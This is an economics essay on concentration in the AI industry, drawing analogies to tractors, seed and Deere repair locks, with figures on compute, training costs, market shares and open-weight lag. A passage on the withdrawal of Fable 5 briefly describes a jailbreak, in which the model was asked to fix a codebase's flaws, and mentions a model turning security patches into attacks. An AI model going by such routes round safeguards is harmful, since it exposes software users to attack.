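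This would widen the gap between people who own property and people who live on their wages, but the process differs from farm consolidation. Farmers who adopted tractors early used them to work their neighbours' land, whereas a law firm that adopts AI early has no particular use for more land and gains none when a competitor fails. The gain could just as easily go to a retired couple who bought a house in the right city decades ago.

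### Computing capacity

Of the candidates for the scarce asset, computing capacity is the one AI users need most directly. In the short run it looks much like land. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Chip makers depend on special fast memory and on advanced packaging, which joins the parts together. Epoch AI found that the four largest chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, took more than 90% of the supply of both in 2025. Elsewhere, Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing to raise the price of frontier access for those willing to pay, while everyday users move to smaller models.

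Over several years, the resemblance between computing capacity and farmland fades. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Better methods of running models add to this growth. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew much faster than raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold. By contrast, American farmers' harvested acreage had levelled off by around 1920.

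Chips also lose value as newer ones improve. Epoch AI has estimated that performance per dollar improves 49% a year. At that rate, chips sold in three years will do 3.3 times as much for the same money as chips sold today. A firm that bought up chips to hold them, as investors hold farmland, would lose most of what it paid.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the new capacity could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents at once, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. They assume that memory is the bottleneck, work out how many chips could be built with the memory shipped from 2025 through 2027, and multiply by the number of agents each chip can run. Working day and night, these agents would put in as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. The same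 chips could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open-weight model.

These figures count hours of running time, which is a poor guide to how much of the work would be good enough to use. Delays in building data centres could also lower the figures. Even so, with so many agents available, the largest firms would struggle to buy up all the computing, although they could still outbid others for the fastest service.

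Chip owners may have the opposite problem. Li and Bye calculate that just a fifth of the new capacity, sold to customers at current prices, would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading AI companies' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To sell all those agent-hours for $1 trillion, they would have to cut prices by roughly 60 to 80%. Chip owners would then be less like landlords than like farmers selling a bumper harvest at low prices, unless cheaper agents created enough new demand to use the extra capacity.

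Whether chips stay scarce depends largely on how buyers respond to lower prices. The evidence from app stores covers only one kind of demand. A company might have little use for a hundredth app but plenty of use for agents that check every invoice or test every part. If demand for that kind of work is elastic, a price cut would raise total spending, and chips could stay scarce for years.

For now, the companies that own the scarce chips are mostly not the ones that make the models. Almost all the capacity OpenAI and Anthropic use belongs to their cloud partners, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so a large part of what its customers pay goes to the companies that own the data centres.

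## AI suppliers, training costs and open models

Chip owners collect a large part of what AI customers pay. The labs that train the models compete for the rest, and few can afford to train the best models. Tractor making had narrowed to seven main firms by the early 1930s, and the cost of frontier models could reduce the number of AI labs even further. So far the market has grown fast enough to support several labs, and open-weight models follow the leading models within months.

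### Training as a fixed cost

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) divide the cost of a general-purpose AI model into three parts. Pre-training, which creates the model, is by far the largest single cost. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular use, costs much less. Inference adds a small cost each time someone uses the model. The company pays for pre-training once, however many customers it has.

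Suppose a training run costs $1.5 billion. A company with 100 million customers needs $15 from each to pay for it, while one with 10 million needs $150. The smaller company has to charge more, lose money or train a weaker model. The same model can edit text, check code and give health advice, so a lab that has paid for training can enter another industry for little more than the cost of fine-tuning.

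Tractor makers had fixed costs too, but they could sell a good design for years. AI labs replace their models within months, and each generation tends to cost more. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for leading AI systems grew about threefold a year for 15 years. The computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $130 million in 2023.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, puts the cost of a frontier training run at about $1.5 billion in 2026 and $18 to $38 billion in 2030. He assumes that labs use 2.5 times as much computing each year and that the price of computing falls by 25% a year, or by only 10% if memory chips stay scarce. With a 25% decline, the cost of a run grows by a factor of 2.5 × 0.75, or 1.875, each year, which is about 12-fold over four years and gives $18 billion. The forecast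 depends heavily on how fast labs increase their computing. If they only doubled it each year, with the same 25% decline in price, a run in 2030 would cost about $7.6 billion.

AI developers that follow the leaders spend far less on training. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, puts the training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at $340 million and that of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, at $5.4 million. The comparison makes DeepSeek-V3 look somewhat cheaper than it was, because such estimates usually leave out the trial runs before the final one. Matsuoka expects the cost of reproducing the previous generation's abilities to fall towards $5 million by 2030, as long as someone keeps publishing good open models to build on.

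### Natural monopoly and market growth

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several could. Korinek and Vipra argue that rising training costs push AI towards natural monopoly, because a market of a given size can support fewer labs. But the market is also growing, and they were unsure whether costs or expected profits would rise faster.

The hypothetical market below puts numbers on the race between the two. It assumes labs keep 40% of their revenue after paying for inference, and the rest of the calculation is division.

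| | Market revenue | Left after inference | Yearly cost of staying at the frontier | Labs the market can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year | $50 billion | $20 billion | $4 billion | 5 |
| Next year, if revenue doubles | $100 billion | $40 billion | $12 billion | 3 |
| Next year, if revenue quadruples | $200 billion | $80 billion | $12 billion | 6 |

In 2025, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing to develop its models and about $2.7 billion on inference, against revenue of $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI. It kept 40% of its revenue after inference, so it would have needed more than $10 billion in revenue to cover the development computing alone.

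It passed that figure within months. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third, about 12 times as much as in the third quarter of 2025. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has grown more slowly, about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

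That $10 billion pays for running the models as well as training them, so it isn't the kind of fixed cost on which the argument depends. It equaled almost 60% of revenue, up from 55% in the first half of the year, when Anthropic spent $8.9 billion and had revenue of $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). About half of the third-quarter bill was for computing that Anthropic had rented at short notice and at much higher prices.

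OpenAI's revenue has grown only as fast as its costs. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue tripled in a year, from $13 billion to over $40 billion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports testimony by OpenAI's president that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, also triple the previous year's figure.

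Market growth has therefore offset the rise in costs for both companies so far. But growth may not make room for more labs, because labs choose how much to spend on training. A lab whose revenue quadruples can train a much larger model, and its rivals then have to match it. The yearly cost of staying at the frontier in the table would then rise with revenue, and the number of labs might never reach six. Anthropic has signed commitments worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, including about $121 billion with Google's cloud business. Google also trains rival models and has invested in Anthropic.

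### Whether a leader could pull away

Epoch AI roughly estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If their capacity quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80% of the total within five years. Epoch AI offers this as a simple illustration and expects the two companies' growth to slow as they run out of computing capacity to take over.

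Some rivals have already pulled back. xAI, Elon Musk's lab, had one of the world's top three models 17 months after its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that anyone with enough money could enter. By spring 2026, xAI had agreed to rent an entire data centre to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Several smaller labs had dropped out earlier. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai.

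Old hardware gives established companies another advantage. Running a model means moving data out of memory, and Matsuoka calculates that in 2026 this costs a newcomer about $0.174 per petabyte (a million gigabytes), including the price of current chips. A company that has already recovered the price of its older chips pays only $0.054 to keep them running. It could charge $0.10 and profit, while the newcomer would lose money on every request at that price. Matsuoka expects the gap to narrow from 3.2-fold to about twofold in 2027 and then widen again.

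This advantage goes to the owners of old chips, who usually aren't labs. A new lab can rent the chips, as a small farmer hired a reaper, but the owner may keep most of the saving. Old chips use more electricity for the same work and have too little memory for the largest models. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that raising money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing. But Anthropic could show lenders a large and growing business, which a newcomer can't.

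Korinek and Vipra also ask whether the market could tip, leaving one or a few firms dominant, as happened with many online platforms. They find that network effects, the gain each user gets when others join, are much weaker in AI. A ChatGPT user benefits little from other people's subscriptions, except that those people's conversations can help to train the next model. That help matters less if each extra conversation adds less than the one before. Habit is more of a barrier to competitors, since people tend to stay with the assistant they know.

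A newer risk is that a lab with the best model can use it to develop the next one. Korinek and Vipra argue that this could let a leader pull further ahead if progress doesn't get harder too quickly. Anthropic wrote in its November 2026 share-sale filing that it might soon meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", as Rijo reports. Such a speed-up would concentrate the market only if one lab had it well before the others, since the labs' order may not change if they all automate their research at about the same time.

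### What the concentration index measures

Measures of concentration in the AI market depend heavily on what counts as a supplier. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's own products had 39% of spending on generative AI, Microsoft's had 30% and Google's had 7%, according to the data Korinek and Vipra used. Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models. Leaving out the small suppliers, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of market concentration is about 2,500 if OpenAI and Microsoft are counted as separate sellers and about 4,800 if they are counted as one source of models.

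Du calculates how the index changed over three years.

| First quarter of | HHI | Equivalent number of equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,558 | 2.2 |
| 2024 | 3,215 | 3.1 |
| 2025 | 2,290 | 4.4 |
| 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 |

The last column is 10,000 divided by the index. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, while DeepSeek's rose from nothing to 13% in 18 months. The index fell 54% overall. Du concludes that the market is correcting itself and that competition authorities can be less concerned for now.

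Du calls the 2026 market "moderately concentrated", a label for markets that score between 1,500 and 2,500 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. That range comes from the 2010 merger guidelines of the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission. Under the guidelines that replaced them in December 2023, any market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, which includes the AI market in every year of Du's table.

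The data are a bigger problem than the label, because Du had no sales figures and estimated market shares from proxies. His main sources are a list of prices for 318 models, Epoch AI's records of how labs trained their models, and 62 historical prices he collected himself. DeepSeek's 13% is also hard to believe as a share of revenue, because China's six leading AI firms together earn only about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. It could be closer to a share of use, since cheap models can process many tokens for little money.

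The market looks more concentrated when measured by revenue. In August 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion and OpenAI's was over $40 billion (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*). Their shares alone would put the HHI above 1,800 unless all other sellers together earned more than about $75 billion. Outsiders cannot rule that out, because Google's revenue from AI models is hard to separate from the rest of its business.

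Du is probably right about the direction of the trend up to 2025. When Korinek and Vipra wrote their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. A year later, 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4. In blind comparisons of the two best models, people would have preferred the leader's answers only about 52% of the time.

The lead has changed hands since then. Anthropic was earning $9 billion a year at the end of 2025, less than OpenAI, but had overtaken it by the following August. A company can lose its lead even in a market with few sellers, as Ford did with tractors. Its Fordson dominated American sales in the early 1920s, but International Harvester led the industry by the 1930s.

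### Price cuts in 2026

Labs cut prices repeatedly in 2026, and by November the two leaders charged the same per token for their top models. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices on new models and negotiated discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. Its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, about a tenth less than it would have risen without them.

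In 2024 Korinek and Vipra compared the AI market to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of nearly identical products undercut each other until the price just covers the cost of serving one more customer. This is good for users, but no seller earns back the cost of training. A price war can therefore lead to concentration if the weaker labs run out of money and the survivors raise prices. Many online platforms developed this way after years of losses.

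Judging by its accounts, Anthropic doesn't yet seem to be in that position. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but this included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its margin before stock-based pay and donation charges fell from 19% to 15%, mainly because of the expensive short-term computing. A lab with a smaller market share and the same training bill would be in a worse position.

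DeepSeek's R1 is the clearest case of an open-weight model forcing prices down. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, one of the first models to reason at length before answering, and R1 arrived in January 2025 at $0.55. Du argues that o1's price must have reflected market power, because nobody could have sold reasoning that cheaply if it were inherently expensive. But DeepSeek's model may also have been more efficient, so lower costs could explain part of the difference. The effect on prices was brief. By Du's figures, reasoning models cost 83 times as much as ordinary ones in the third quarter of 2024. After R1 came out, they cost half as much as ordinary models, but one quarter later OpenAI's o3 had raised the ratio to 23.

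### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed models, which customers can use only through the company that made them or its partners. In a similar comparison in October 2025, the lag was about three months.

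The two halves of that result are hard to reconcile, because eight points also separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That is between GPT-5 (150.0), from August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), from November 2025, so by this measure Kimi was five to eight months behind. Its score could plausibly be from 148 to 159, and a small change would move the estimated lag by months. The length of the lag therefore depends on how close a score must be to count as catching up.

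Open-weight models lag closed ones by longer in some subjects. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open-weight model at cyber tasks in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, had scores that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On questions about assembling IKEA furniture, the lag was about seven months.

Across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind closed models in 2026 on tests with public questions, and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model doing so, measured at every 5 percentage points on each test. It was shortest in early 2025, around the release of R1, and has grown since.

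Cloutier and colleagues find the opposite trend, with open-weight models catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three periods, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long an open-weight model took to match the first leading closed model of each period. It took 8.5 months in the reasoning period, which began with the preview of o1 in September 2024. In the current period of AI agents, it took 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2. They describe the time as halving in each period, but the latest decrease is between 29% and 44%, and three periods are too few to establish a trend.

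| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's overall index, October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI's overall index, May 2026 | 4 months |
| Public benchmarks, 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues' agent benchmarks, August 2026 | 4.8 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Private benchmarks, 2026 | 8 to 10 months |

The estimated lag behind the o1 preview is about four months or 8.5 months, depending on the method. R1 came out a little over four months after the o1 preview and passed several of its scores on individual tests, so counting those scores gives the shorter lag. Cloutier and colleagues instead averaged the tests and found R1 still 12 points short. An updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025, which gives their estimate of 8.5 months.

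Open-weight models probably do better on public tests than on private ones partly because their developers train on similar problems or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. Closed labs do some of this too, but they also learn from many paying customers. Private tests can understate the ability of open-weight models, because researchers who want to keep their questions secret often run these models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. Some closed labs have also had partial access to supposedly private questions. Open-weight models seem to lag closed ones by roughly six to eight months on demanding work and by less on routine tasks.

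A lag of this length lets the leading labs charge a premium for a new ability for roughly half a year. After that, customers can switch to an open-weight model if it can do their work.

### What limits the pressure from open models

Only 3.6% of businesses on the corporate-card platform Ramp use open-source or Chinese models. More than half of the businesses on Ramp pay for AI, so this is about one in sixteen of those that do. Payment records may miss firms that download a model and run it on computers they already own, or that buy software that contains an open-weight model.

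Total use of open-weight models is much larger than one would expect from the number of firms using them. Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models for others, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That was twice the volume that developers sent directly to OpenAI's models at the end of March. A small number of software companies using open-weight models very heavily could explain the difference. Customers who never switch can still benefit, since a lab may cut its prices to keep them. The $600 million that Anthropic lost to lower prices doesn't show how much of the pressure came from open-weight models and how much from OpenAI.

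Hardware is the first obstacle for a firm that wants to run a good open-weight model itself. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, needs about 750 gigabytes of fast memory, or roughly ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, by Matsuoka's figures. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, ten chips cost about $14,600 a month. A 20-person firm with median AI spending among Ramp's customers pays about $326 a month for all its AI. Smaller open-weight models can run on a laptop, but they are further behind the frontier.

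The chips also have to be kept in use to keep costs down. Matsuoka cites a study in which the cost of a million output tokens on identical H100 chips ranged from $0.21 to $15.25, depending mostly on how fully customers used them. Running a model therefore has a threshold size, and hosting companies reach it as owners of reapers did, by serving many customers. Matsuoka puts the price of GLM-5.2 at about a sixth of that of leading closed models. Small firms can use open-weight models through these hosts without owning chips, but the hosts need the same scarce chips as everyone else.

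Reliability often matters more than price. Cloutier and colleagues found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, yet they still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better tools around it. In the earlier example of a $100 task with $20 of checking, a $3 model that failed half the time brought the average cost to $73. An open-weight model at 50 cents that failed 60% of the time would bring it to $80.50 ($0.50 for the model, $20 for checking and $60 for failures). The firm would spend $7.50 more per task with the open-weight model, so it has no reason to use that model in bargaining.

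Customers also can't see how far ahead the closed labs are. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that Anthropic released Fable at most 114 days after it finished training Mythos, the model it offers only to selected organisations. If the delay was that long, adding it to a lag of four to six months behind public models would put the best open-weight model eight to ten months behind what a leading lab has internally. Open-weight developers also hold models back before release, though probably for less time. Unreleased models don't directly lower today's prices, but a lab that has one can respond quickly to a strong open-weight release with a better model.

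The supply of open-weight models depends on companies that could stop releasing them. Korinek and Vipra write that Meta published its Llama models because it earned its money from advertising, so giving a model away cost it little, and because its first Llama was too weak to attract attention any other way. Neither reason applies once a company has a strong model it could sell. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without publishing its weights, and Alibaba, whose open Qwen models are among the most widely used, kept Qwen 3.6 Plus closed the same spring, according to Epoch AI's records.

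Governments could also restrict the publication of model weights for safety reasons. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at about $1,000 per attack, before users had received the fixes. Nobody can recall weights already downloaded, so existing open-weight models would stay in use after a ban or a change of policy. Those models would limit what the labs could charge for today's abilities, but the labs would have more freedom to set prices for newer ones.

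## The power of toolmakers over users

A farmer who had bought a Fordson tractor could keep ploughing with it whatever Ford did next. The supplier of a frontier model keeps it on computers the supplier controls, so it can raise the price, cut usage limits, refuse a customer or switch the model off. It can also start competing with its customers by selling directly to theirs.

Farm machinery has moved part of the way towards this arrangement, since modern tractors depend on software that only the maker fully controls.

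### Machinery, seed and repair locks

In 2018 Deere had 53% of the American market for large tractors, CNH had 35% and AGCO had 7%, according to Farm Action's *Agricultural Equipment Sector Update* (2026). For combines, the shares were 60%, 30% and 7%. Farm Action campaigns against monopolies in farming, but it took these figures from the trade press. These shares give an HHI of about 4,100 for large tractors and 4,500 for combines, compared with about 2,700 for all tractors in the 1930s. The market for all farm machinery is less concentrated, and Deere had about 35% of it in 2026.

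Seed is more like a rented AI model than a tractor is, because patents stop farmers from saving and replanting many varieties, so they have to buy seed again each year. *Expanded Intellectual Property Protections for Crop Seeds Increase Innovation and Market Power* (Fuglie and MacDonald, 2023) reports that Bayer and Corteva accounted for 72% of American corn acres and 66% of soybean acres in 2018–20. It also reports that the prospect of charging more led seed companies to spend more on research. Farmers therefore got better seed for some of the extra money they paid because of market power, and AI users could likewise get better models if labs spend their margins on training.

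Deere's power over repairs comes from small computers called electronic control units, which it began installing in its large machines in the late 1980s. A big tractor or combine can now have more than 20 of them. Many repairs, including some that farmers used to do with a wrench, now end with connecting a software tool that reads the fault codes and reprograms a unit. According to the *Amended Complaint* (2025) filed by the Federal Trade Commission and five states, Deere gave the full tool only to its authorised dealers. From 2017 it offered farmers a weaker version, at $3,160 for the first year, that could not reprogram anything. One Deere employee expected the price to be "cost prohibitive for nearly all customers".

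Dealers therefore did all repairs that needed the full tool. They charged $130 to $200 an hour in 2024, while independent mechanics charged less on average in all but two states. Farmers often learned too late that they needed a dealer. Of 2,958 fault codes that only a dealer could resolve, only 185 came with a message to call one.

Farmers can't easily switch from Deere to another brand. A new machine costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, Deere expects a combine to last about 17 years, and an owner who switches may lose the data the old machine collected. Nobody can predict the repair bill over a machine's life, so competition between tractor makers does little to hold down the price of repairs. Partly for this reason, Judge Iain Johnston refused in June 2025 to end the FTC's repair case against Deere early, according to the Paul, Weiss law firm's memo *FTC Settles Right to Repair Monopolization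 Case Against Deere*. Deere had argued that it couldn't monopolise repairs that its dealers perform, but Johnston held that control over who can enter the market was enough.

No court has decided whether the allegations are true, and Deere denies them. Deere settled with the FTC and the states on 8 July 2026. The settlement requires Deere, for ten years, to offer farmers and independent mechanics the same repair software its dealers have, on "fair and reasonable" terms. Deere must also offer any new tool once more than half of its dealer locations have it. Ferguson (2026), the FTC's chairman, gave the end of 2026 as the deadline for the existing tools. The FTC notes that the order has legal force only once the judge signs it, and Farm Action reported over the summer that the court had delayed final approval.

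Deere has also agreed to pay $99 million to farmers who bought dealer repairs after January 2018. Johnston gave preliminary approval in May 2026. Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026) reports that he amended the order in August and set a fairness hearing for 19 January 2027. More than 200,000 farmers may be eligible, so the average payment would be under $500 before legal costs. According to a court document cited in Tsai's *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (2026), the settlement equals 26 to 53% of what farmers overpaid, which implies overcharges of roughly $190 million to $380 million. Farmers who stay in the settlement lose the right to sue for more. Koons's *Farmers have until Dec. 31 to file claims in Deere settlement* (2026) quotes a campaigner who objects that farmers have to decide whether to stay in without knowing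 how many people will share the money.

Access may not change much by itself. Tsai also quotes a *Wired* report that Deere's newer repair service had about a thousand daily users a year after its launch, in a country with 1.8 million Deere machines. Machines don't break every day, so daily use is a poor measure of demand, but *Wired* also found that Deere was struggling to make customers aware of the service.

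### Approved customers and early access

Deere's restrictions affected people who already had its machines, but AI labs can also decide who gets to use their models. Anthropic launched two closely related models in June 2026. Anyone could use Fable 5, but only selected organisations, which Anthropic calls its Glasswing partners, could use the more powerful Mythos 5, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI's Sol also began as a preview for trusted partners and selected organisations. Axios describes early access as a status marker among AI insiders.

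The safety case for an approved list is strongest in computer security. A model that finds faults in software is useful to both defenders and attackers, and if a lab lets the defenders use it first, they have time to make repairs. But a list also gives its members a commercial advantage that other firms can't buy. Californian tomato growers in the 1960s were in a similar position when canners decided whose crop to take.

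Both concerns can be valid for the same model. A bank on the list may use it to repair its systems, which benefits its depositors, and also to write ordinary software faster than a competitor, an advantage unrelated to safety. Restricting dangerous tasks instead of customers would avoid much of this problem. Anthropic tried that with Fable 5, which blocks a wide range of security work for everyone, and many users complained that it blocked too much.

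Suppliers can also change the terms of use. With Fable 5, Anthropic required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to bypass the safeguards. It acknowledged that this was a real disadvantage with customers. A law firm that has promised its clients not to leave copies of their documents with anyone else may be unable to use the model.

Tighter usage limits can have the same effect as a price rise but are harder to notice. If a $20 plan covers 100 long jobs a month, each costs 20 cents. If the supplier runs short of chips and cuts the allowance to 50, each costs 40 cents, although the plan still costs $20. Subscribers experience such limits as lockouts like those O'Malley described. A supplier can avoid rationing by paying more for computing, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026, or by charging more for speed, as OpenAI does with its faster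 modes.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States, and to Anthropic's foreign employees. The Commerce Department used its export controls, which restrict who can receive sensitive technology, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check who was foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

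The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. By its account, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and a demonstration had found a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find.

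Anthropic also said that the US government, the British AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It had warned that narrow jailbreaks were probably unavoidable, and argued that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would stop every lab from releasing anything new.

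Much less is known about the government's side. *Fable's Return and Fallout* quotes a letter of 26 June in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that weeks of talks had produced "significant progress" and that the company had committed to working with the government on standards for security assessments. The letter allowed Mythos 5 back for selected government organisations. On 30 June the department lifted the controls, according to a notice from Anthropic that Willison (2026) reposted, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after it disappeared.

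Lutnick's letter would make sense whether officials had found a real danger or had used the order to win commitments from the company. The only technical account comes from Anthropic, which had good reason to play down the danger. But Anthropic clearly opposed the shutdown, so renting a tool lets governments, as well as suppliers, shut it off, whereas no government could have stopped every Fordson tractor in the country in one evening.

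Being able to turn a model off remotely is also a safety measure. If the jailbreak had let thousands of people attack hospitals, turning the model off within hours would have been very useful, and nobody can do that with downloaded weights. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Customers may face lasting costs from the episode. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, another law firm's memo, advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on the nationality of their AI users. Small companies usually don't have a compliance department to do that, as large ones do.

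### What a supplier's fees do to an importing country

A country without frontier labs depends on foreign suppliers even when none of them cuts off access. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models what happens when a foreign monopolist charges as much as it can.

The model economy has two sectors. One makes services using only skilled and unskilled workers. In the other sector, many firms sell slightly different products and can adopt AI, which replaces all of their unskilled workers. The AI supplier charges a usage fee on each unit a firm produces and an access fee that each firm pays once, whatever its size.

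The usage fee raises the firms' costs. In an invented example, a product costs $11 to make without AI, or $6 in skilled labour plus the usage fee with AI, and firms set the price by adding 25% to their costs. If the fee rises from $2 to $4, the cost rises from $8 to $10, which is still less than the cost without AI. The price rises from $10 to $12.50, so consumers pay $2.50 more because of a $2 increase in the fee. If they spend $1 billion on these products either way, they get 80 million units instead of 100 million, while the supplier's income from usage rises from $200 million to $320 million.

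The access fee reduces the number of firms. With a 25% mark-up, a fifth of the $1 billion, or $200 million, is left to cover fixed costs. If each firm has fixed costs of $1 million, 200 firms can survive. An access fee of $250,000 per firm cuts that number to 160, so consumers have fewer products to choose from.

The supplier can raise its fees only until firms would rather go back to working without AI. In the example, a firm that pays no access fee would accept a usage fee of up to $5, which brings its cost back to $11. With the $250,000 access fee, the most it would accept is 11 × (1/1.25)^(1/4) − 6, or about $4.40.

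Limiting only one of the fees can make things worse. If the usage fee can't exceed $2, AI saves firms so much on each unit that the supplier could charge them about $2.6 million for access before they stopped using AI, and only 56 firms would be left. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that governments would need to limit both fees.

Whether the country gains overall depends on three terms:

Real income with AI ÷ real income without it = (C₀ / C₁)^α × (F / (F + φ))^(α / (σ − 1)) × (Y₁ / Y₀)

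*C₀* and *C₁* are the cost per unit without and with AI, *F* is a firm's own fixed cost, and φ is the access fee. *Y₀* and *Y₁* are national income without and with AI, measured against the price of services. α is the share of income that households spend on the AI-using sector, and σ measures how readily they switch between products. A σ of 5 gives the 25% mark-up.

If α is one half, the usage fee $4 and the access fee $250,000, the first term is 1.049, a gain of 4.9% from cheaper production. The second is 0.972, a loss of 2.8% from having fewer products. Multiplied together, they give 1.02, so the country ends up poorer if income, which the third term measures, falls by more than about 2%. Income can fall because the fees go abroad, and because the displaced workers crowd into services and push down wages there.

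Unskilled workers can lose their jobs to cheap AI and then pay more for products when the price of AI rises. The price rise doesn't bring their jobs back, because firms still find AI cheaper than people.

The model assumes a single supplier, but several labs repeatedly cut their prices in 2026. Most businesses that build on AI models also pay by the token with no large access fee, so the effect on the number of firms is probably small at present. The model also assumes that all profits leave the country, which fits Portugal or Kenya much better than the United States. But low prices today don't remove a danger in the model. Athey and Scott Morton point out that a country whose own industry has declined has less bargaining power later, and that a hostile trading partner might come to control its supplier.

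### Suppliers that compete with their customers

Unlike Deere, which doesn't grow corn, the companies that sell AI models also sell products made with them. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) points out that Anthropic sells model access to companies that make coding tools while selling its own, Claude Code. OpenAI has been buying companies that make applications for coding, personal finance and health, and Google has put its models into Gmail and Maps. Based on figures in Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together receive nearly 90% of what developers pay for access to models.

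Ramzanali and Wheeler's main example is from 2025, when Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a popular coding tool, after reports that OpenAI might buy it. An Anthropic cofounder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company moving towards a rival. OpenAI hadn't bought Windsurf when Anthropic acted, so the decision went beyond the usual reluctance to supply a competitor's subsidiary. In 2026 SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI, signalled that it would probably buy Cursor, a coding tool that lets users choose among many companies' models. Ramzanali and Wheeler predict that a purchase would give Cursor and xAI a reason to favour each other, but this isn't evidence that they have done so.

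A lab can also squeeze a customer without cutting it off. Suppose an independent coding tool buys $20 of tokens a month for each user and has $10 of other costs, so it has to charge at least $30. If supplying those tokens costs the lab only $8 and its other costs are also $10, the lab could sell its own tool for $25 and make $7 a user, and the independent tool couldn't match that price without losing money.

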